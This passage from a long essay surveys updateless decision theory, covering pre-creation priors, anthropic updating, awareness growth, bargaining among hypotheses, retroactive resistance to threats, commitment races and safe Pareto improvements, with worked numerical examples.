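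Designers who on Sunday expect threateners to predict well will want an agent that refuses Monday's threat. But the designers on a team may disagree. If one puts r at 0.01 and another at 0.05, the agent refuses if they use the average, 0.03, but pays if they defer to the more cautious designer. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify how the team should combine its beliefs.

### A prior from before the agent existed

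An agent can go back further and judge its policies by a prior that doesn't assume it was ever built. The agent never held such a prior itself, so it has to borrow or construct one. It could borrow its designers' beliefs, but not every agent has a maker with beliefs. Humans, for example, were made by evolution, which has none. Alternatively, the agent could imagine a reasoner that knows its code but is uncertain whether anyone will ever run it, and therefore whether the agent will exist.

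*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post from early 2011, turns this into a decision problem. Two boxes hold $100 each, and you may take both or only box B. A trustworthy being tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for possible embryos and created only those he predicted would grow into people who take only box B in this situation. His predictions were very accurate, but not perfect.

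Suppose he guesses right 95% of the time. Let v be the value of your life apart from the money, and count never existing as 0. Judged from before your creation, the policies are worth:

- box B alone: 0.95 × (v + 100)
- both boxes: 0.05 × (v + 200)

If v is 1,000, taking box B alone is worth 1,045 and taking both is worth 60. If v is 0, box B alone is still better, at 95 against 10. But if you start from the fact that you exist, you compare $100 with $200 and take both. A causal agent also takes both, unless it evaluates its policy as of a time before Prometheus read the blueprint.

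Aris Katsaris, a commenter, proposed a much harsher version, in which you choose between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus creates only people who he believes will choose mutilation. Katsaris would take the million, since he already knows that he exists. Suppose that a life is worth 10, the mutilation takes away 5, the money adds 1, and Prometheus predicts correctly 95% of the time. Before creation, the expected value of choosing mutilation is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, and that of choosing the money is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. An agent that uses a pre-creation prior, and treats Prometheus's guess as depending on its policy, therefore mutilates itself.

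The same reasoning can undo the agent's resistance to threats. Suppose a builder creates an agent only if he predicts, without error, that it will pay threateners. A threatener then predicts, also without error, whether the agent will pay. According to the agent's first beliefs, refusing is better, because a refuser loses nothing and a payer loses 1. From the standpoint before its creation, a refuser never exists and gets 0, while a payer gets v − 1, where v is the value of existing, so paying is better if v is above 1. An agent that judges from before its own creation escapes some earlier commitments but becomes subject to whatever its maker demanded.

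The post then replaces Prometheus with evolution, which it calls Azathoth. Evolution tends to produce people who have many descendants. According to the argument, if you take one box in the Prometheus problem, you should also have as many children as possible, by immoral means if necessary, to make it more likely that you exist. The post presents this as an argument for readers to refute.

Many replied that evolution doesn't predict anyone. You exist because your ancestors reproduced, and they had never heard the argument. A policy of having many children is therefore, at most, weakly linked to your existence. Suppose the policy raises the probability that you exist from p to p + δ but lowers the value of your life from v to v − c. Adopting it makes sense only if δ × v > (p + δ) × c. With p = 0.5, v = 1,000 and c = 50, δ has to be above 0.026, which seems far too high for a process that never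 examined you. This reply removes the practical worry about evolution, but the problem remains for any maker who examines its creations, including the designer of a program.

### Does an agent learn anything from the fact that it exists?

One commenter under *You're in Newcomb's Box* warned against updating on your own existence. Normally, you might see a piece of evidence or fail to see it, and the two possible revisions to your beliefs balance out. Nobody ever observes that they don't exist, so here the revisions can't balance. Another commenter answered that you are updating on the being's report about Prometheus, which could have been different. That is true of the report, but the step from "I exist" to "Prometheus must have expected me to take one box" still uses existence as evidence.

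Philosophers have several rules for agents that do update in this way, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post, sets out three. Suppose a builder tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, there is one copy of the agent and one other observer, and if it lands tails, there are five copies and fifteen others. The copies can't tell themselves apart.

| Rule | How it weighs a possible world | Probability of tails |
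| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-indication assumption | By the number of observers who have this evidence (1 against 5) | 5/6 |
| Self-sampling assumption, counting all observers | By the share of observers who have this evidence (1/2 against 1/4) | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling assumption, counting only observers with this evidence | Excludes only worlds where nobody has this evidence | 1/2 |

An updateless agent never updates its prior, so it doesn't have to choose between the rules, but it does have to decide what it cares about. Suppose somebody offers every copy a bet that wins 3 on tails and loses 10 on heads. If the agent cares about the copies' total winnings, accepting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If it cares about the average per copy, accepting is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, likewise works out how agents should act in such problems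 without calculating anthropic probabilities.

An agent that updates on its own existence can also lose money. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking they offer another that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. They sweeten both bets very slightly. If Beauty uses the self-indication assumption, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. If she also follows evidential decision theory, she counts the winnings from both wakings, since she expects to choose the same way each time. She then values the second bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 plus the sweetener. She accepts both bets and loses about 5 whether the coin lands heads or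 tails. An updateless Beauty values the second bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she declines it.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that this refutes Beauty. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she no longer has Sunday's perspective when she wakes, and according to the post she has no reason to act as though she did. This objection has more force against a pre-creation prior, because Beauty at least existed on Sunday, whereas no agent could have made a commitment before it existed. A defender of a pre-creation prior has to hold, as a basic principle, that agents should follow the policy that is best by some prior, whether or not anyone was in a position to act on that prior.

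### Broad priors and Lizard World

If nobody's actual beliefs seem good enough, the designers could give the agent a very broad prior and let it learn the rest. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate and halves the weight for each extra bit in the program. An agent that updates can learn a great deal starting from such a prior, because the prior rules out few possibilities.

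An updateless agent may learn much less. Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy is the one an updating agent would follow. Suppose the program for Lizard World is ten bits longer than the one for Earth, giving it 1/1,024 of Earth's weight. On Earth, let q be 0.4 and r be 0, so that a policy of refusing saves the agent 0.4 on average. An updating agent pays when threatened, so the lizards reward payers. If their reward is above 0.4 × 1,024, or about 410, paying is the better policy under the broad prior. The agent then pays threateners on Earth to earn a reward in a world it knows it isn't in. Further evidence that it is on Earth makes no difference, because the lizards reward it for what it would do on Earth.

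An agent that updates can have a similar weakness. If its prior gives enough weight to a god who rewards people after death for avoiding apples, it may never eat one. But unlike the updateless agent, it can drop Lizard World as soon as it sees Earth. Another reply is that a broad prior also contains worlds with the opposite rewards, so they cancel out. They would have to cancel very closely, because in this example a surplus of 410 on one side changes what the agent does. The threshold of 410 depends on the programming language used to measure program length. In a language where Lizard World takes twenty extra bits, the reward would have to exceed about 420,000.

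Demski also describes a version of counterfactual mugging without strange inhabitants. The predictor asks for $100 on tails and repeats the demand every week, based on the same toss. On heads, it would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. After 100 weeks, a paying agent has lost $10,000. Under the original prior, paying for those weeks is still worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = $495,000, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects readers to feel more foolish each week, especially if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Some readers don't, because they see a hundred demands based on one toss as a single demand with higher stakes, and they are right if the prior is fixed.

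He objects more generally that updateless agents do well in such problems only if they already have the right prior. A real agent would have had to learn that it faces an honest predictor and a fair coin, and its prior would have to contain nothing else that affects the choice, which is almost never true of a broad prior.

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P₀ be its original prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what that prior would become if the agent updated on each successive piece of information.

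- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by an earlier stage of its beliefs, P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

Learning-UDT also applies to P₀, so an agent that satisfies it is still updateless in the long run. This limits which priors are acceptable, because P₀ must eventually recommend the same decisions as its updated versions. The broad prior above fails if the lizards' reward is large enough, because P₀ then recommends paying threateners on Earth, while P₀ updated on evidence about Earth recommends refusing. Demski leaves open whether any prior rich enough to learn from satisfies Learning-UDT.

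Eventual Learning changes the agent instead of the prior. If the agent sees the coin in week 1, and in week t uses its beliefs from week t/10, rounded down, it pays the weekly mugger for nine weeks and then stops. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent goes on paying, because the beliefs it uses always predate the latest toss. In the threat game, however, an agent with this rule refuses Monday's threat only until the beliefs it uses catch up with the day it learned of the threat. A threatener who can keep the demand open for longer than that will still get its money. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that an ordinary UDT agent can refuse to learn, and he doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

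### How should beliefs change when the agent thinks of something new?

An agent can avoid Lizard World by starting with a short list of possibilities it takes seriously and adding others as it thinks of them. Open-minded updatelessness does this by rebuilding the prior from current principles each time. Those principles must then determine how much weight a new possibility gets and what happens to the old ones.

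The best-known rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility and learns nothing else, the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose an agent has thought of two sorts of threatener, both perfect predictors, and gives probability 0.6 to the sort that reads code and 0.4 to the sort that studies past behaviour. It then thinks of a crazy threatener, who makes the threat regardless of what the agent would do.

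| Weight given to the crazy sort | Reads code | Studies behaviour | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 2 | 1 |

Both rows keep the ratio at 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires, yet the agent should refuse in the first row and pay in the second. The rule therefore does not determine the number that decides whether the agent should pay.

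The rule may also be wrong to keep the ratios fixed. Pettigrew presents a counterexample from Anna Mahtani. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, so you give "Bob" and "a tenant" probability 1/2 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their ratio of 1 to 1, the second tenant gets probability 0, which is plainly wrong. *Awareness revision and belief extension*, published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, tries to rescue the rule by specifying which old propositions correspond to which new ones, but its author describes this as a partial proposal.

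In an example from Pettigrew, you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, so you give 1/4 to each of the four positions. "Liberal" is now twice as probable as "conservative", even though the new division looks reasonable. An agent that divides its belief equally can likewise get whichever answer it likes in the threat game by choosing how finely to divide the possibilities. If it distinguishes one kind of accurate threatener from the crazy kind, it gives the crazy kind 1/2 and pays. If it distinguishes ten kinds of accurate threatener, it gives the crazy kind 1/11, which is below the threshold of 1/10, and refuses.

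Steele and Stefansson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because awareness growth can have radical and unpredictable effects on an agent's beliefs. A newly imagined explanation can weaken the case for an old belief. Suppose a copy of an agent's code goes missing, and the agent concludes that an enemy, not a friend, took it. If it then realises that a backup program might have moved the copy, it has less reason to suspect an enemy, and the ratio of the probability that this person is an enemy to the probability that they are a friend should fall. Steele and Stefansson prefer a principle they call Awareness Reflection, under which an agent's present beliefs should fit the beliefs it expects to have once its awareness has grown.

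To see whether any rule has better support, Pettigrew applies six arguments for ordinary updating to awareness growth. Some give no guidance. One shows that a plan to update has the highest expected value, but an agent can't calculate the expected value of its plans for possibilities it hasn't thought of, so the argument permits any response to awareness growth. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes. If one tries to repair the argument by extending the agent's old probabilities, the result is Conservatism, a rule that requires the agent to keep all its old probabilities exactly. If these already sum to 1, as 0.6 and 0.4 do, a new possibility gets probability 0.

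Other arguments support the Weak Reflection Principle, which requires the agent's old probabilities to be a weighted average of those it might come to have. This principle also permits almost any response to awareness growth. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to Jan's being on the left and 1/2 to her being on the right. You may plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, as long as you also plan to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. The two plans average to 1/2, though neither has any justification. This is why Pettigrew thinks the response to awareness growth is so weakly constrained.

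Some philosophers avoid this conclusion because they think that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities. An agent that accepts this view can work out its new prior without consulting the old one, much as Macé, Clifton and Kollin recommend. But it then needs the one correct method for doing so, and the proposed methods give different results.

Letting an agent choose the weight of new hypotheses can cause problems even when nobody is making threats. In *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) examines "open-minded Bayesianism", in which an agent gives each new hypothesis any weight it likes and scales down the rest. Such an agent may never settle on the true hypothesis, even if it is already considering it. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed ten times, and somebody now proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. The proposal gives the tosses probability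 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 1/1,024. With a prior of only 0.01, the proposal ends up with a probability of 91%. When the next few tosses refute it, somebody can propose another that fits everything so far, and this can continue indefinitely. De Heide's solution is to ignore evidence from before a hypothesis was proposed when calculating its probability, so the proposal would stay at 0.01.

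Open-minded updatelessness has a similar safeguard. If a threat makes the agent aware of a new possibility, the agent doesn't count the threat as evidence for that possibility. The weight the agent gives the possibility still depends on its principles, and Pettigrew's results suggest that many principles are reasonable.

### Being unsure which prior one endorses

Demski uses this kind of uncertainty to argue for open-mindedness. Suppose the designers of an AI want to give it the human prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, A and B. A is right, and a superintelligent AI could work this out, but an AI that gave equal weight to both would cause what humans, judging by A, would consider a catastrophe. The designers want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use it, so they want it to update on this question. Demski thinks people also don't yet know which prior they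 endorse, so they should change their prior as they find out.

In the threat game, let q be 0.4 under both candidates, and let r be 0.01 under A and 0.08 under B. An agent that gives equal weight to both puts r at 0.045 and pays. If it discovers that it endorses A, it refuses from then on.

Sylvester Kollin, who helped to devise open-minded updatelessness, replied that the original theory had two specific grounds for revising a prior. The agent could become aware of new possibilities, or it could reflect philosophically on how to set priors, which might even reveal that one prior is objectively correct. Demski wants agents to learn in other cases too. An agent that follows the original theory keeps paying the weekly mugger because repeated demands don't reveal any new possibility or principle, whereas an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops because enough time has passed since it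 saw the coin.

A subjectivist may object that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its most accurate account of the world. Demski answers that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. In symbols, P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y, meaning that if she learned that Bob gives X probability y, she would too. An agent can likewise defer to the prior it would endorse after more thought.

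Critics ask how the agent can tell which revisions are safe. Other agents can punish an agent for changing which prior it endorses, just as they can punish it for responding to a threat. A threatener might try to persuade the agent that B is the right prior. Demski is willing to assume this problem does not arise to get clean theoretical results, as long as the resulting theory behaves sensibly when the assumption fails.

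Another objection is that ordinary UDT can already handle the two candidates. For example, one envelope might contain $100 and the other a loss of $10,000, with the answer to a long calculation determining which is which. An updateless agent whose prior describes exactly this setup will do the calculation and open the right envelope without changing its prior. Demski replies that some hypotheses interfere with this.

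### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies and will find out which soon after it is switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In the simple version, only what happens in the actual world counts. In the other version, humans care about having the thing they value in every possible world, including worlds where humans value the other thing. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours".

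| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Nosy neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, an updateless AI finds out what humans want and provides it. In the nosy-neighbour version, it makes rainbows whatever it finds out, because they take fewer resources to make. A commenter thought this was the right answer, since under either hypothesis what humans value doesn't depend on which world is actual. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what humans want. But if humans really value only one of the two options, and the odds only express the AI's ignorance, half the time the AI ignores their actual values after learning what they are.

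His remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The fallback is the policy that an updating agent would follow. The AI then looks for a policy π that does at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, and among these picks the one that maximises the product

(V₁(π) − V₁(fallback)) × (V₂(π) − V₂(fallback)) × …,

where V₁(π) is the expected value of π if hypothesis 1 is true, and so on. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. A second version gives more probable hypotheses more weight. With nosy neighbours, the fallback is worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, and every change that adds to one figure takes from the other. The AI therefore keeps the fallback and makes what humans value.

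The resulting policy is still the best one under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as distinct from the "honest" prior, which expresses what the agent believes. One of his earlier calculations shows how the two can differ. An agent has $500, and the predictor will ask for $100 up to five times over the same coin. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

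| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an ordinary updateless agent pays all five times. This calculation uses a fallback of zero wealth. If the fallback were the updating agent's policy of never paying, the agent in the tails branch would gain nothing from any payment, so the agent wouldn't pay at all.

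Bargaining does badly in the threat game for the same reason. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that the threatener predicts perfectly and that it is crazy. The fallback is to pay, which loses 1 under both. Compared with paying, refusing gains 1 if the threatener predicts and loses a further 9 if it is crazy. Bargaining therefore rules out refusing, even if the crazy hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, unless the agent can offset the loss with gains elsewhere under that hypothesis. But if the agent treats the two as a single hypothesis about threateners, with a 0.05 chance that the threatener is crazy, refusing loses 0.5 on average and paying loses 1, so it refuses. The outcome depends on how the agent divides up its beliefs, which the bargaining formula doesn't settle.

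Demski acknowledges a related failure, which occurs when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that whatever is good under one is equally bad under the other. No policy can then improve on the fallback under both, so at least one factor in the product is always zero, and the formula gives a policy that benefits all the other hypotheses the same score as one that benefits none. A very broad set of hypotheses would have this problem because it would contain an opposite for each of its members. Demski suggests requiring agreement only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values, but he hasn't worked out how to choose it.

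## Would acting from an earlier standpoint stop threats that have already been made?

Suppose the agent does adopt the policy. It reforms on Tuesday, judges its policies from Sunday's standpoint, and on Wednesday refuses the demand of a threatener who committed on Monday. The threatener still carries out the threat, and the agent loses 10. If the policy protects the agent, it does so by making such threats rarer, because some threateners foresee the refusal on Monday and never commit.

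### How much foresight does resistance need?

Let f be the chance that the threatener foresaw on Monday that the reformed agent would resist retroactively, refusing even threats made before its reform. A threatener that foresaw this makes no threat. Otherwise it expects payment and commits to the threat. An agent that resists loses 10 × (1 − f) on average, and an agent that yields loses 1, so resisting is better only when f is above 0.9.

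This is the earlier condition, 10r < q, with q = 1 and r = 1 − f. If there is only a 40% chance that any such threatener exists, both losses shrink in the same proportion and the threshold stays at 0.9. It does move with the stakes. For a threatened loss L and a demand d, resisting is better when

f > 1 − d/L.

| Threatened loss | Demand | Foresight needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
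| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| $150 million | $100 million | 33% |

The last row is Soares and Fallenstein's virus. Resistance works best against threats that demand a lot relative to the harm, and worst against small demands backed by enormous harm, so a threatener that knows this can demand less. If the agent puts f at 0.7 and the threatened loss is 10, it will pay any demand below 3. A causal agent would do worse, because it would pay any demand below 10.

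A threshold of 0.9 is hard to reach because foresight requires four things. On Monday the threatener had to examine this agent, forecast that it would reform, forecast that the reform would cover earlier threats, and believe that the agent would hold firm when the demand came. If each of these is 97% likely given the ones before it, f is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, which is below the threshold, so the agent should pay.

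The most doubtful forecast is that the reform would cover earlier threats. A causal agent left to itself turns into Son-of-CDT, which gives in to threats made on Monday, so a threatener that worked out what a causal agent wants its successor to do would have expected the successor to give in. The threatener needed evidence on Monday that this agent's reform would go further, such as a plan its designers had published. If the idea first occurs to the agent on Tuesday, and nobody could have predicted this, it can't have deterred anyone who committed on Monday.

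### Three kinds of earlier threatener

The value of f depends on which kind of threatener the agent is likely to meet. A forecaster modelled both the agent and its likely reform, while a snapshot reader modelled only the unreformed code. An indiscriminate threatener committed without regard to the agent, like the crazy predictor in the game of Chicken or a machine set to threaten every trading program on a market.

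| Threatener | If the agent would pay | If the agent would resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster | Threatens, agent loses 1 | Makes no threat, agent loses 0 |
| Snapshot reader | Threatens, agent loses 1 | Threatens, agent loses 10 |
| Indiscriminate | Threatens, agent loses 1 | Threatens, agent loses 10 |

If forecasters never err, f is their share of the threateners that the agent might face. If 92% are forecasters, resisting loses 0.8 on average, which is better than paying. If 70% are, resisting loses 3 on average.

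Sunday's calculation fails for snapshot readers because it assumes that refusing prevents the threat. The code that the reader actually copied had no policy of refusing, and the reader was right to conclude that this code would pay. If a hundred agents reform on Tuesday and each refuses a snapshot reader's threat, they lose 1,000 in total, not the 0 that Sunday's calculation gives. Paying would have cost them 100.

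Resistance can still deter a snapshot reader who hasn't committed yet. Someone who keeps Monday's copy for a year may hear of the reform in the meantime and give up the plan. But then the reform caused the change of mind, so Son-of-CDT would refuse that person's threat too. Retroactive resistance therefore adds only protection against forecasters to what Son-of-CDT already provides.

Any agent can also refuse for the sake of its reputation. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, notes that even an agent that cares only about consequences won't hand its lunch money to a bully if doing so would invite much more bullying. In the threat game, refusing in public leaves the agent 9 worse off than paying, so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than nine later threats of the same size. This reasoning is causal and needs no earlier standpoint.

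A story the philosopher Derek Parfit told in 1984 shows that it matters when the threatener commits. One person on a desert island owns a bomb and forces another to work by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The victim visibly becomes someone who always ignores threats, and the slavery ends, because the owner makes each threat afresh and never threatened to disregard such a change. If the owner had bound himself beforehand to set off the bomb whenever the work stopped, the change would have killed them both. In Parfit's sequel, the owner forgets about the change and threatens the victim over a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore that one.

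### Could the agent tell them apart?

A threat's arrival seems informative, since a perfect forecaster would not have threatened an agent that resists, but the agent can't act on that information. As with Alice in Chicken, acting on it would defeat the purpose, because if the agent paid whenever it was threatened, forecasters would foresee the payment and threaten it.

The agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether it has received a threat. The best source would be the threatener's program, which shows whether the threatener used the agent's code as an input and whether it also predicted reforms. Past behaviour helps too, since a threatener that has also threatened agents known to refuse threats is probably indiscriminate. A threatener that spared an unreformed agent because it expected that agent to reform does forecast reforms.

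The test need not be perfect. Suppose that half of the threateners are forecasters and half are snapshot readers. The test mistakes 10% of forecasters for snapshot readers, and 5% of snapshot readers for forecasters. The agent resists those that look like forecasters and pays the others. If forecasters can predict the test's verdict, the 10% that will pass as snapshot readers make threats and collect 1 each. All the snapshot readers make threats. The agent pays 95% of them and refuses 5%, for an average loss of 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. Its overall loss is

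0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.775,

compared with 1 for always paying and 5 for always resisting.

This rule gives threateners a reason to make themselves ignorant. A forecaster that knows the agent pays snapshot readers can delete its model of the reform, or hand the decision to a machine that threatens everybody. The agent then has to work out why the threatener became indiscriminate, and treat it as a forecaster if it did so expecting to profit. The agent will usually have less evidence about that earlier decision.

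### Commitment races

Threateners can claim an earlier standpoint too, just as the agent does. Kokotajlo's post is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them "bullies", because they make threats when they think the victim might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first gets its way, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

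"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it before they know much about each other. The result is a commitment race, in which each side commits sooner than would be best for everyone.

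An agent that judges from an earlier standpoint acts as if it hadn't yet learned of the other side's commitment, and so treats itself as the first mover even though it isn't. Suppose the agent reasons from Sunday that the threatener will adapt to its policy, and so it refuses whatever happens. The threatener reasons from Saturday that the agent will adapt, and so it carries out its threat whatever happens. If the agent goes back to Friday, the threatener can go back to Thursday. Choosing an earlier date doesn't resolve the conflict, because each side assumes that the other's policy depends on its own, and they can't both be right. The agent then loses 10, and the threatener is also worse off for carrying out the threat.

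Both policies can look good beforehand, just as committing to dare in a game of Chicken looks good to two AIs that each expect the other to swerve. If every agent expects the others to adapt, none of them will adapt, and all of their expectations will be wrong.

Agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They go to war when they meet years later.

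A small example shows how the two standards differ. Two agents, A and B, have 10 units of a resource to divide. A can use all 10, but B can use only 5.

- The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of what it could use, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33.

If A holds out for 6.67 and B holds out for 5, together they ask for 11.67. Each thinks it is resisting a bully, and neither becomes more flexible by acting from an earlier standpoint.

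### Would capable agents avoid the clash?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. His remedy, which Alice could have used against Bob, is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time. The other side then gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, however early it committed. He expects some correct version of this reasoning to cover all such cases.

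The same idea greatly reduces the expected loss from retroactive resistance. Take a threatener that gains 1 from payment and loses 4 by carrying out its threat. If the agent pays with probability 0.79, the threatener expects 0.79 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so a threatener that foresees this policy makes no threat. Against one that doesn't foresee it, the agent loses 0.79 + 0.21 × 10 = 2.89 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always refusing. Partial resistance beats paying when 2.89 × (1 − f) is below 1, so f only has to be above about 0.65. The agent does need to know roughly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and the threatener has to predict a probability instead of a simple yes or no.

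Wei Dai is less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agrees that he has no derivation from first principles, and says he was describing properties that a solution should have.

Soto's doubts are about priors. An opponent can copy Yudkowsky's method and penalise anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, which gives others a reason to adopt the opponent's idea. Whether an agent should stand firm or adapt then depends on how likely it thinks others are to adapt. That belief comes from an early prior, which may differ between agents.

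Greater intelligence may not remove the difficulty. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but they can also find better tricks for getting a little more for themselves. He puts the probability that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily below 50%. Both his estimate and Yudkowsky's confidence are guesses about minds that nobody has observed.

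Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Soto about mature agents, but worries more about early ones, which may become wise too late. He also points out that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Potential victims don't have to solve the problem alone if someone else punishes threateners.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, shows how fragile the optimistic arguments can be. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) Its original argument relied on each side declining to simulate the other until it had committed. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. That left a narrower hope that a slight overlap between the two sides' commitments need not escalate into disaster.

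### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on who should yield might still agree to make the clash less costly. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off regardless of their original strategies. Formally, a transformation T of the players' programs p qualifies if their payoffs U satisfy U(T(p)) ≥ U(p) for every player and every p, with strict inequality in at least one case.

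Suppose two countries would otherwise fight over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't have to agree on who deserves it. The example is from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra move, conceding, that gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so it would never concede by default. Before the game, the players agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" as tokens and to let the announcements determine their real moves and payments.

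| Announcements (first player, second player) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8. If both announce "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Each payoff in the last column is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' preferences between moves don't change, and they have reason to announce whatever they would have played. Two drivers that stubbornly act from ever earlier standpoints will still both announce "dare", but each will lose 2 on average instead of 9. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players make payments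 produced such improvements much more often than earlier methods did.

An agent might still fear that joining such a scheme will make others bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem using programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy, and switches to a better outcome if the defaults clash and the other program proposes the same switch. If the players are certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate, each does at least as well by renegotiating. Under similar assumptions, a more flexible version guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, so a clash leaves it no worse off than giving in completely. The proof assumes that players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni leaves open what happens when one side moves first, which is the usual case in a commitment race.

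For a threat that already exists, the answer depends on whether the threatener left room for such an arrangement. Suppose Monday's commitment has a clause that reduces the loss from 10 to 2 if the agent refuses, provided that the agent bargains as though the loss were still 10. An agent that puts f at 0.95 refuses anyway, and the clause cuts its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that puts f at 0.7 must still pay, even though a loss of 2 would lower the threshold for refusing to 0.5. If it refused because of the smaller loss, the threatener would lose money by including the clause and so would have left it out. DiGiovanni calls this kind of condition participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part.

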